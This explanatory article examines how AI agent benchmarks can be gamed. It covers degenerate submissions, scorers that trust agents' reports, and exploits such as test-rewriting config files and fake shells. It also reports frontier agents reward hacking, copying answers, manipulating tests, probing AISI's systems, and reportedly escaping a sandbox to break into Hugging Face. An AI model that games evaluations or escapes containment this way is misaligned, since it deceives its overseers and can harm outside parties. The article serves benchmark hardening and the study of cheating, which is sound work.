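Some benchmarks ask for numbers instead of actions and score them by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. An entry that always predicts the same number can do well on this metric. If the true values have mean μ and variance σ², the expected error of a constant prediction c is

σ² + (μ − c)²

The error is smallest at c = μ, where it equals the variance. An entrant who doesn't know the mean can sometimes calculate it from leaderboard scores, as in the Kaggle example in the second section, where the scores of two constant submissions were enough.

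Now take a forecaster that has some real skill. Its predictions have the same mean and variance as the true values, and a correlation of ρ with them. Its mean squared error is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

This is larger than σ² whenever ρ is below 0.5. With a correlation of 0.4, the forecaster has an error of 1.2σ² and loses to the constant, even though its predictions, unlike the constant, help to tell high values from low ones. If it moved each prediction 60% of the way towards the mean, its error would fall to (1 − ρ²)σ², or 0.84σ², which is lower than the constant's.

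The metric is right here, since the forecaster's bold predictions do miss by more on average. The mistake is treating low error as a sign of skill, which is especially tempting when most true values are zero. If 95% of them are 0 and the rest are 1, an entry that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.05.

Dividing by the variance makes the lack of skill visible. The usual measure is

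R² = 1 − (mean squared error)/σ²

which gives the best constant a score of exactly 0. The bold forecaster gets −0.2, and its more cautious version gets 0.16.

A score can even reward useless work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent design benchmarks and treated low scores by the models that attempted them as a sign of success. They point out that the agent could do well by setting impossible tasks, so they required its own reference solution to score at least 0.9 before any other model attempted the tasks. An LLM judge also reviewed each benchmark for faults, and only benchmarks that passed could be selected.

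### Grading the report instead of the work

A scorer can also go wrong by relying on an agent's account of its work. ComtradeBench asks agents to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log. Its original scorer allotted 30 of 100 points to correctness. It awarded them by comparing the number of submitted records with the number the agent said it had submitted, and never checked the records against the true ones.

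Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, tested this scorer with prepared submissions. They show how little the data mattered:

| Submission | Score | Agreement with the true records (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records, consistent report | 0.987 | 1.0 |
| Invented records, consistent report | 0.987 | 0.0 |
| No records, tidy description and log | 0.648 | 0.0 |

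A submission with correct records but a contradictory report lost 0.398 points, while one with invented records lost none. The empty submission earned almost two thirds of the marks for good paperwork. Partial credit can therefore hide a degenerate entry among weak but honest ones, whereas a pass-or-fail score of 65% for an empty file would stand out.

Scoring the records themselves still gave every model the same score, because the benchmark's standard harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results for the agent. Zhang and colleagues also had to make the models do these tasks. With both changes, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

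In MedAgentBench, the unreliable report of success comes from the benchmark's own software. Agents read data from a simulated patient-record system and add data by sending a type of web request called POST. The harness checks that each POST request is formatted correctly, then returns a message that it was "accepted and executed successfully". *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* found no code that executes these requests, so the patient records never change.

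The benchmark's designers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The scorer uses the success message as evidence that the agent completed the task. Of the 150 tasks that involve an action, 60 are graded entirely from the transcript. For the other 90, the scorer also checks the stored records, but it still judges the new entry from the transcript and never reads the entry back.

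The published success rates on these tasks, from 0% to 71.33% across 12 models, measure how well agents compose the right request, which takes real skill, but they cannot show that an agent updated a record. The design may also put careful agents at a disadvantage, because an agent that rereads the record to check its work will find the old data and may waste steps trying to repair an error it did not make.

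The same audit shows that checking the final state can still pass wrong solutions if the tools are faulty. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, a tool that adds mobile data should refuse when the customer's line is suspended, but that check was disabled. The auditors altered 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool, suspending the line beforehand and restoring it afterwards. The scorer passed all of them, but failed all of them once the auditors repaired the tool. The original reference solutions never trigger the fault, and nobody has measured how often real agents do, so it may rarely affect scores in practice.

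### Inert agents on safety benchmarks

A do-nothing agent may deserve a high score on a safety benchmark because it does no harm, but the score is misleading when readers take it as evidence of good judgement. AgentHarm, for example, gives agents harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task they complete. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate an agent's safety on AgentHarm as 1 minus the average share of the grading criteria it meets. An agent that stops at once should meet none of the criteria and therefore get a perfect safety score.

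They did not run such an agent, but a weak model came closest to that result. Of the 18 models they compared on three safety benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm, with a score of 0.89. It also had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a difficult science test, and the second-lowest robustness on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent resists instructions planted by an attacker. A generally cautious model should have done better on InjecAgent, so the AgentHarm result may partly reflect an inability to finish the tasks.

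Weakness can't be the whole explanation, though. Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm, while the much stronger o3-mini scored 0.77. AgentHarm records refusals separately from this score, so a model that refuses can get the same score as one that tries and fails.

R-Judge provides a clearer case. It shows a model records of what other agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. The main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). An entry that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is simply the share of records that are unsafe, π, which gives

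F1 = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, so an entry that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. That beats 5 of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can distinguish safe from unsafe records to some degree. It also nearly matches o3-mini, which scored 0.702 and correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records. Llama-3.1-8B behaved much like the constant entry, clearing only 4% of the harmless records.

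Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, scores a model that always gives one answer at 0.5, no better than guessing. No similar correction works for InjecAgent when a model produces unusable output. The share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100%, and counting the invalid ones as safe would make a broken agent look robust. Wang and colleagues excluded invalid outputs from the main score, and also calculated the score with all of them counted as safe and with all of them counted as successful attacks.

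AgentDojo, which also tests resistance to planted instructions, measures security and usefulness separately, so a do-nothing agent would score well on security but poorly on usefulness.

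## Submissions aimed at the scoring program

The agents in the previous section passed because the scorer checked too little. A submission can also interfere with the scorer. Most coding benchmarks have to run the agent's code to grade it, and that code can change the tests or report false results.

In security engineering, a trust boundary separates what an outsider can change from what a system relies on. In a benchmark, it should separate the agent's files, programs and messages from the scorer's tests, correct answers and recorded score. If a submission can alter anything on the scorer's side, its author can choose the score. The false acceptance rate f from the first section then depends on that choice and can be as high as 1.

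### Two coding benchmarks with open boundaries

A submission to SWE-bench is a patch, a set of changes to a project's files. The harness applies the patch inside a container, an isolated software environment, and runs the project's tests. Before running them, it restores the official test files, which undoes any edits to those files but leaves new files in place. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang and colleagues exploited this with a patch that adds a nine-line configuration file. The testing framework loads the file automatically, and the file changes every reported test result to a pass. The tests for each fault still run and fail, but the harness reads only the altered report, so the same patch passes all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

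Zhu and colleagues found that in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from freelance software jobs, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without completing any of the jobs. The test results were reported accurately, but the tests no longer measured whether the jobs were done. A benchmark has to protect its tests as well as the path by which their results reach the scorer.

### The Berkeley audit of April 2026

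In April 2026, Wang's group at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight benchmarks in the blog post *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that the group's exploit agent solved no tasks, yet scored 100% on five benchmarks and about 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer tasks.

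The group's instructions for auditors describe an especially simple flaw in FieldWorkArena, a benchmark of practical field work. One of its scoring functions checks only that the last message came from the agent and gives full marks without reading it, so an empty message would pass. Any dummy agent would expose this flaw, but none of the dummies in the previous section would have exposed the flaw in SWE-bench, where an empty patch scores zero. To find that kind of flaw, an auditor has to read the scorer's code and write a submission that exploits it.

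### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

In May 2026 the group presented BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through such an audit. The agent was Claude Code in all the reported experiments. It works in three main stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the agent reads the benchmark's code to find out how an evaluation starts, where the scoring happens and which of the scorer's inputs a submission can influence. It also lists every task.
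2. Flaw scan: it searches for eight classes of flaw, with leads from conventional code-analysis tools. For each finding it records the evidence, the severity and the tasks affected.
3. Exploit construction: it writes an exploit, runs it, studies the tasks that the exploit failed to pass and revises it until the score stops rising. It then checks the exploit against a set of rules.

The eight classes, which the first section outlined, come from the group's review of earlier incidents. The table gives an example of each.

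| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in one container |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers |
| Code execution | AgentBench runs some answers to its database tasks as program code |
| Judge prompt injection | WebArena pastes the agent's answer straight into the judge's prompt |
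| Weak text matching | On some WebArena tasks, a list of numbers passes if it includes the right one |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench does not treat an error during grading as a failure |
| Reliance on untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write |
| Excessive permissions | An AgentBench container can control the other containers on its host computer, which its tasks do not require |

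The rules are meant to exclude cheating by whoever runs the benchmark. An exploit must start the evaluation through the official entry point and use the benchmark's own agent software, or a minimal agent if there is none. It may not modify the benchmark beforehand, recite memorised answers or download files, and it may use only information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. A script usually replaces the language model and returns prepared responses, so the degenerate submission contains no model that could solve a task.

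Two of the exploits do not clearly follow these rules. MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, used a fixed random seed to split public data from Kaggle contests into a training set and a hidden test set. The exploit could therefore download the original data, repeat the split and submit the correct answers. In the WebArena exploit, the script that replaced the model also answered the harness's requests to the LLM judge and approved its own work. Part of the exploit's 100% score on WebArena therefore depends on access that an ordinary entrant, who controls only the model, would not have.

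BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks it audited, and Wang and colleagues describe the scores on nine of them as near-perfect. The exception is AgentBench, whose scorer ran part of an answer as code. The exploit used this to replace the scorer's comparison function with one that always returns a match. It passed all 300 database tasks but none of the other 603.

In the audit, the coding agent also reported 219 distinct flaws, but the exploits confirmed only the ones they used. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. One flaw in a shared harness is enough to push the score close to 100%. The successful exploits relied most often on a shared environment or on results that the agent could alter.

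### Patching and attacking again

Wang and colleagues next had a second coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. BenchJack then attacked the patched versions to find new exploits. The table shows the hack rate (the share of tasks that an exploit passes without solving them) before the patches and after the new attack.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Original hack rate | After patches and a new attack |
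|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning engineering | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | Work on the command line | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software faults | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | Network management | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Harder software repairs | 100% | 23% |
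| AgentBench | Several kinds of agent task | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer tasks | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | 100% | 6% |

The patches cut the hack rate by more than half only on the last four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues put these four through three rounds of patching and attack, which brought the rate below 10% on all of them and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

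The exploits that survived the first round on those two benchmarks resemble the dummies in the previous section. On WebArena, a fixed answer listing every number from 0 to 999 and a few common words still passed 52 of the 812 tasks. On OSWorld, an agent that waited for a few steps and then declared the task impossible passed 29 tasks, all of which were impossible.

A low hack rate alone does not show that a repair worked, because a scorer that rejected everything would have a hack rate of zero. Wang and colleagues report no test of whether honest solutions still passed after the patches. One of the OSWorld patches accepts a declaration that a task is impossible only after at least three other actions, so it could fail an agent that correctly declared this sooner.

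### Why a shared environment resists patching

In Terminal-Bench, a patch can fail even when its logic is sound, because the agent works with full administrator rights in the same container where the tests later run. In the original exploit, the agent replaced the container's download tool with a fake one. When the test script used this tool to fetch its test runner, it received a program that reported success.

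The patched harness surrounded the real test output with a random secret code and ignored everything outside it. BenchJack's next exploit replaced the shell, the program that runs the test script. The harness used the shell to print the code, run the tests and print the code again. The fake shell printed a passing result between the two copies of the code without running any tests. The code showed which run the text came from but not whether the tests had run, because the agent had supplied the program that wrote the text.

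On SWE-bench Verified, the patches banned every kind of configuration file that the testing framework loads automatically. The new exploit put similar code in an ordinary part of the project, which the tests also load. The benchmark can hardly ban changes to the project's code, because its tasks require them. The exploit passed 400 of the 500 tasks, and most of those it missed came from Django, a web framework whose tests report their results in a different format.

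NetArena's scorer runs the agent's code inside its own process and uses a library function to decide whether two network graphs match. The patch restored the scorer's functions if a submission had changed them. The new exploit changed the library function instead, so that it always returned a match.

Wang and colleagues compared the ten benchmarks and found that patches usually held if the scorer read its data from a process, user account or container that the agent did not control. SWE-bench Pro had moved furthest in this direction. Its patched harness interprets the test results outside the container, gives the agent's code no network access and keeps important files read-only. The hack rate fell to zero for projects in languages other than Python, but for some Python projects, the agent's code could still run alongside the tests and print false results for the outside program to read.

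Isolating the hidden answers did not stop the exploit on MLE-bench. The patched version kept them on the host computer, outside the agent's container, and chose a new random seed each time, but it left Kaggle's original row numbers in the data. The exploit used those numbers to look up the answers in the public files and again passed 74 of 75 contests. This is a failure of task validity that changing the scorer cannot fix, because the answers are already public.

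### When an attacker finds nothing

In the repair experiments, Claude Code was both the attacker and the defender. If it tends to overlook some kind of flaw, it is likely to do so in both roles, and the hack rate will fall to zero with the flaw still there. An attack can fail on tasks that are still exploitable. BenchJack's exploit passed all 369 OSWorld tasks a month after the April audit had scored 73%.

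The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that an attacker finds a certain exploit in one attempt out of five. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three in a row all miss it is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

so a defender who stops after three failures would overlook the exploit about half the time. Further attempts reduce this risk, unless the exploit is one that the attacker could never think of.

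Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, tested what happens when a stronger model later attacks a scorer that a weaker model has patched. They used Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, to repair the scorer for KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. In their repair loop, one instance of the model attacks the scorer and another patches it. The loop ends when three attacks in a row fail.

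In the simplest version, the attacker could not read the scorer's code and the tasks did not share their patches. The attacker ran out of exploits after two rounds. Two stronger models then attacked the repaired scorer. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 20% of attempts, or 52% when it received descriptions of published exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% without those descriptions, the same rate as before the repairs. The weak attacker's failure to find more exploits was therefore almost no help in predicting Claude's success rate.

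When the weak attacker could read the scorer's code and the tasks shared their patches, the success rates of both stronger models fell to zero. Reading the code also led an attacker to an exploit in KernelBench, which measures speed as the running time of a reference program divided by that of the agent's program. The attacker slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick, though that result is consistent with a success rate of up to about 6% per attempt.

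Access to the code may also explain much of the gap between BenchJack's results and those of Zhong and colleagues on command-line benchmarks. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks by any shortcut they could find, without showing them the scorers. On 323 of the tasks (16%), at least one model succeeded. On Terminal-Bench 2.0 the figure was 13 of 89 tasks, while BenchJack, which had read the scorer, passed every Terminal-Bench task. The lower figure is a better guide to what an agent might find by chance during an ordinary evaluation, but BenchJack's is closer to what a dishonest entrant could do, because anyone can read the code of a public benchmark.

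Zhong and colleagues also measured the harm patches can do. Their full method includes a third agent that attempts each task honestly, and the loop discards any patch that makes that agent fail. For KernelBench, they saved computing time by checking patches against a single reference solution instead. That solution did not use the standard method of submitting a custom program, so a patch that blocked the method could still pass the check. The final scorer rejected every exploit but also every honest solution from the two stronger models. After a further repair, it accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Claude's, and still blocked all the exploits.

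With the third agent in place, the results on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks were more mixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate as an attacker fell from 39% to 17%, but its success rate when working honestly also fell, from 76% to 65%. Some of the new tests were too narrow. In a task about a faulty statistical program, for example, they rejected legitimate repairs that used a slightly different formula.

### Moving the verdict out of reach

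The alternative to patching is to redesign the benchmark so that nothing the agent controls decides the result. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework called SplitBench that does this. The agent works in one environment. When it has finished, the framework copies its files into a fresh environment, where a small program runs them on the test inputs and returns their output. A separate program, outside both environments, holds the correct answers and compares the output with them.

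One task in SplitBench is to extend a small programming language so that an expression returns every second letter of "abcdef". An ordinary test would check the result and report a pass, and the agent's code could forge that report. In SplitBench, the test environment returns only the value, "ace", and a program outside it checks whether the value is right, so a message that all tests have passed has no effect. A forgery would have to contain the correct values for inputs the code has never seen, which on a well-designed task requires solving it.

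Coding agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 to the new design, at a median cost of about $10 each. Most of the other tasks require something that SplitBench cannot check, such as a running server, or set a speed target. The new scorers matched the old ones on 98.7% of 1,374 ordinary attempts. The separation is incomplete for most of the DeepSWE tasks because Houlamy and colleagues did not change the tests of whether old features still work, which can number in the thousands. A submission could still forge the results of those tests.

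The converting agents also wrote 429 attacks on the scorers. The original scorers accepted 230 of these and SplitBench accepted none. That zero proves little, since Houlamy and colleagues admitted a converted task only once it had rejected all of its attacks. Their second test is more informative. They had Claude Opus 5.5 attack every converted task twice, once with a description of the framework and once with all of the scoring code except the answers. The model's own safeguards stopped some attempts. Of the 307 it completed, 64 passed without solving the task:

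| How the attack passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Weak tests in the original task | 47 |
| Answers that were already public | 12 |
| Code that produced the expected values without the required feature | 3 |
| A mistake in the conversion | 2 |
| A flaw in SplitBench itself | 0 |

Most of the remaining passes exploit weak tests rather than tampering with them. In one task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file. The original test only checks that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so the attacker wrote down every number below ten million. Isolating a weak test does not fix it, because a submission can pass without tampering.

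These results have the same limitation as BenchJack's. Claude Opus 5.5 converted the tasks, reviewed the conversions and carried out the attacks. It was also instructed not to break out of its container or attack the network controls, so the experiment did not test those barriers.

Moving the scorer elsewhere is a weaker measure on its own. According to Houlamy and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues put the scorer for a set of Terminal-Bench tasks in its own container, yet the strongest attacker that could read the scorer's code still succeeded in 63% of attempts. The agent's code still ran where the scorer produced its result. What passes between the two environments also matters. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes an automatic way to limit this, in which the evaluator runs the reference solution, records which files it changes and passes only those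 files to the scorer.

*BenchShield* (2026) describes two attempts at Terminal-Bench 3 tasks that received full marks even though the scorer was isolated and nobody had altered it. In one, the scorer rebuilt the submitted program from scratch, but the program's source code had switched off an internal check that the scorer relied on. In the other, the agent downloaded the hidden labels and based its answer on them.

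### What maintainers have changed

Neither Buntz's report nor the BenchJack paper includes a reply from the maintainers of the audited benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe their patches as "merged or proposed" without saying which ones the maintainers adopted. Houlamy and colleagues examined how several coding benchmarks worked in late 2026, and found that the agent's code could still influence the grading in all of these:

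| Benchmark | Where grading happens | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | In a fresh container with the agent's patch | The scorer reads a log in which the patch can print passing results |
| SWE-Lancer | On the machine that the agent used | The agent's changes are still there during grading |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | In the agent's container | The agent can replace tools that the tests need |
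| DeepSWE v1.1 | In a separate environment with the agent's patch | Files that the patch adds are present when the tests run |

According to a comment in SWE-bench's own code, a patch can print passing results. The harness catches this only if the test command also ends with an error.

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in 2026, but for reasons other than the configuration-file exploit. Its review, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, cites tests that reject correct solutions and models that had seen the solutions in training. Wang and colleagues mistakenly cite the review as evidence that the tests accept incorrect solutions. The faults OpenAI describes would lower an honest model's score, whereas the exploit raises the score of a model that cheats.

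The Terminal-Bench team now has an agent try to exploit each task once during review, and people then read the results. The benchmark runs on software called Harbor. Harbor's developers proposed a tool called the Rewardkit Worker in October 2026, after an audit of the benchmark's scorers, and Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt it. The tool runs submitted code under a restricted user account, so the code cannot report its own result. The correct answers stay in the same container as that code, protected by file permissions, and each task's author decides whether to use the tool.

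Some newer benchmarks include such protections from the start. *sudo L7* (2026), which tests advanced software engineering, copies its marking criteria into the container only after the agent has stopped. It takes the grade from the grading program's output rather than from a score file, which an agent could have altered, and it checks that nobody has modified the program. The grader receives the test results as evidence, but they do not decide the grade by themselves. The harness also flags suspicious traces, such as altered system software or a score file that existed before grading began.

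## Whether these flaws distort the rankings of real systems

Auditors wrote scripts that score 100% on SWE-bench Verified, but someone comparing real coding agents needs to know whether a sound scorer would rank those agents differently. Degenerate submissions like these scripts cannot answer that question, because they show what the scorer will accept and not what the ranked agents submitted.

### The case that the order survives

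A defender of leaderboards can accept all the results of the Berkeley audit and still trust the rankings, because many of the exploits required someone to study the scoring code and write an attack on it. The ranked systems were attempting tasks such as repairing software or serving customers, and when they failed, they probably submitted a bad patch rather than a forged test report. If none of them exploited a flaw, the flaws did not raise their scores.

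Even a flaw that helps real systems can leave the order intact. Suppose that the scorer never rejects a success and accepts the same share f of every system's failures. The formula from the first section then becomes

S = f + (1 − f)p

The score still rises with the true success rate p, so the better system stays ahead on average, but the gap between two systems is multiplied by 1 − f. With f = 0.2, a true gap of 5 points becomes 4, which hardly matters. With f = 0.8, it becomes 1 point, which luck can easily reverse. With f = 1, every system scores 100%.

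Critics reply that real systems do use such flaws, and use them unequally. Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking now emerges spontaneously in leading models, so nobody has to tell an agent about a flaw. If some models exploit flaws more often than others, a modest difference can reverse a ranking:

| System | True success rate | Undeserved gain | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 points | 60% |
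| B | 55% | 10 points | 65% |

System A solves 60 of 100 tasks and system B solves 55, but the scorer wrongly credits B with 10 more, so B appears to lead by 5 points. If A had also gained 10 points, the table would show 70% against 65%, and the order would still be right despite the inflated scores. The order reverses when B's gain exceeds A's by more than the true gap. If A gains nothing, B needs to get more than 5 of its 45 failures past the scorer, or more than one in nine.

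As with the loopholes that models learned in training, a system's gain from a shortcut depends on how often it tries the shortcut and how often the scorer rewards the attempt. Frequent attempts therefore do not prove that a ranking is wrong.

The defender's argument also depends on entrants being honest. A dishonest developer can exploit a flaw on every task, even if ordinary agents rarely find it by accident.

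### Shortcuts that agents found for themselves

Some ranked systems have taken shortcuts without anyone building an exploit for them. On SWE-bench, the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 copied fixes from commit history, the record of changes kept with a project's code. The copied patches worked, so this was a failure of task validity. Shao and colleagues found a similar case on SWE-bench Pro, where public commits revealed the official fix for a task from the OpenLibrary project.

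*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, documents many cases of reward hacking. It focuses on OpenAI's o3, but METR had noticed similar behaviour in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, and all three models are now old. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, METR staff manually reviewed runs with unusually high scores. This method finds the cheating that raises scores most but can miss a shortcut that turns a poor result into an ordinary one. Such small gains could still reverse the order of two systems 5 points apart.

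A benchmark of programming puzzles gives a clear example of a distorted comparison. Each puzzle supplies a test function, and the model has to write a program whose output makes the test return "true". The blog post *reward hacking* reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did exceptionally well, even against the larger Qwen3-235B. Its lead was so large that the benchmark's creators inspected the answers. They found that the model was very prone to manipulating the Python language itself to make the test return "true" without solving the puzzle. They might not have checked if the lead had been smaller. The inspection doesn't settle which model is better at solving the puzzles honestly, since a model that cheats often may also be good at puzzles.

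Agents also cheat when the shortcut lies well outside the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed its tests of offensive cyber skills, in which a model must find a hidden string called a flag. AISI tested five models, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all of them tried to cheat in at least some runs without being prompted to. When a configuration error made one test impossible, a model ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, setting off a security alert.

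A worse case occurred in July 2026. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

These attempts don't necessarily distort published results. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind every capability result they publish, and to the best of their knowledge no undetected cheating has raised any of those scores. But reading transcripts takes time, and it may not be enough to make an evaluation reliable. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

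AISI also found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, which weakens the case for trusting rankings. If cheating rose with ability, it would exaggerate the gaps between models but tend to keep their order. If the rate instead depends on how a developer trained the model, as AISI suspects, a weaker model can gain more from cheating than a stronger one, which could change their order.

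### What HackDetect found in 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues published HackDetect in July 2026 to separate unused flaws from flaws that change a score. It examines the records of finished runs. A language model, GPT-5.5, judges whether the evidence establishes that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the scorer gave credit for the result. HackDetect then checks that the cited evidence exists in the run's records. If an agent opens a hidden answer file but does not use it, the run does not count. The exception is a fault in the scorer itself, such as giving full marks to an empty file. In that case the run counts even though the agent exploited nothing.

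The researchers checked HackDetect's labels against their own on 53 runs. It caught 29 of 38 runs in which the agent had copied its answer from a source and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones, so its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

The audit covered 15 benchmarks, and the results differed enormously between them. The table shows some of them.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | How chosen | Runs with a credited shortcut |
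|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | Passing runs | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | Not preselected | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | Already looked suspicious | 21.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 130 | Already looked suspicious | 10.8% |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | Not preselected | 9.5% |
| DeepSWE | 111 | Not preselected | 4.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | Not preselected | 0% |

Across the audit, 431 of the 2,385 runs (18%) had a credited shortcut, but 331 of those came from Frontier Science. Without that benchmark, the share is 5%. Neither percentage is an estimate of how common cheating is on agent benchmarks in general, because the researchers chose some runs that looked suspicious. Even among the suspicious runs from SWE-bench Verified, HackDetect confirmed fewer than a quarter.

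Frontier Science asks for scientific derivations whose solutions appear in published papers. Most of the flagged agents had found the paper and copied out its solution. Shao and colleagues ran two models 480 times each, and their figures make it possible to check what this copying did to the ranking:

| | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-k2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that passed | 283 of 480 (59.0%) | 211 of 480 (44.0%) |
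| Share of passes with a credited shortcut | 65.0% | 69.7% |
| Remaining passes, as a share of all runs | 20.6% | 13.3% |

About two thirds of each model's score disappears, but GPT-5.5 still leads. The remaining passes do not measure ability exactly, since HackDetect misses some copying and a model that copied a solution might have solved the task without copying. But the two models cheated at nearly the same rate, so the inflated scores still ranked them correctly. Two models are too few to show that this would hold for a full leaderboard.

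HackDetect also measures the gap from the first section, G = S_exploit − S_intended, but Shao and colleagues could calculate it in only five cases:

| Case | Gap G |
|---|---|
| WildClawBench gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, a flaw in the scoring process | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, feedback that revealed the target | 0.835 |
| A test of causal reasoning whose data listed causes before effects | 0.621 |
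| Frontier Science, with and without the source paper | 0.447 |

The causal test was a probe the researchers built, and EdgeBench's developers reported EdgeBench's two gaps. The five values show how much an agent can gain by using a shortcut, but they don't show the average distortion, because G leaves out how often agents use the shortcut.

Multiplying the score a shortcut adds by how often an agent uses it gives a rough estimate of its effect on a leaderboard. If a shortcut adds 0.447 to a run's score and an agent uses it in 10% of its runs, the agent's overall score rises by about 4.5 points. To hide a true gap of 5 points between two agents, the weaker one would have to use this shortcut in a share of its runs about 11 percentage points higher than the stronger one.

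### From 0.3% to 37.1% on one benchmark

Estimates of cheating can differ widely even on a single benchmark. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag security puzzles. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that code execution and internet access give agents many unintended ways to solve evaluation tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that NIST's own audit nevertheless found cheating in only 0.3% of Cybench logs, while a study called Meerkat found it in 3.4% of successful runs.

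Kouremetis, writing for the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 of Cybench's medium-difficulty tasks and found that all but one of the models cheated. Cheating occurred in 37.1% of passes, and excluding those passes lowers the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%.

The rates differ partly because NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while the 37.1% is a share of passes. Dreadnode's 22 models made 506 attempts under ordinary instructions and cheated in 78 of an estimated 210 passes. Those 78 are 15.4% of all attempts, which is still about fifty times NIST's rate. Including agents that tried to cheat but still failed raises the share to 33.0%.

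| Source of the figure | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Cheating, as a share of all logs | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | Cheating, as a share of successful runs | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, ordinary instructions | Cheating, as a share of passes | 37.1% |
| Dreadnode, ordinary instructions | Passes with cheating, as a share of all attempts | 15.4% |
| Dreadnode, ordinary instructions | All cheating, successful or not, as a share of all attempts | 33.0% |
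| Dreadnode, severe warning | All cheating, successful or not, as a share of all attempts | 8.5% |

Internet access probably explains much more. The 23 challenges come from public competitions held between 2022 and 2024, and contestants often publish their solutions afterwards. Dreadnode gave every agent tools to search the web and read pages. Without them, an agent could have got the flag without solving the challenge only by remembering a published solution or finding the flag in its own environment.

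The definition of cheating matters most for these searches. Dreadnode's ordinary instructions did not restrict the web tools, but the study still counted an agent as cheating if it used them to look for a published solution or the flag, though not if it searched for a general technique. A security professional who looked up a known solution at work would be doing the job well, so "cheating" is a debatable word for it. The effect on the score is less debatable, because a benchmark meant to measure hacking skill should not reward an agent for finding the answer online.

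Dreadnode also counted every pass with signs of cheating as cheated, whether or not the agent needed the shortcut. HackDetect, by contrast, requires evidence that the shortcut affected the graded result. The 26.1% is therefore a cautious estimate of what the models could do, because some would have found the flag without the shortcut.

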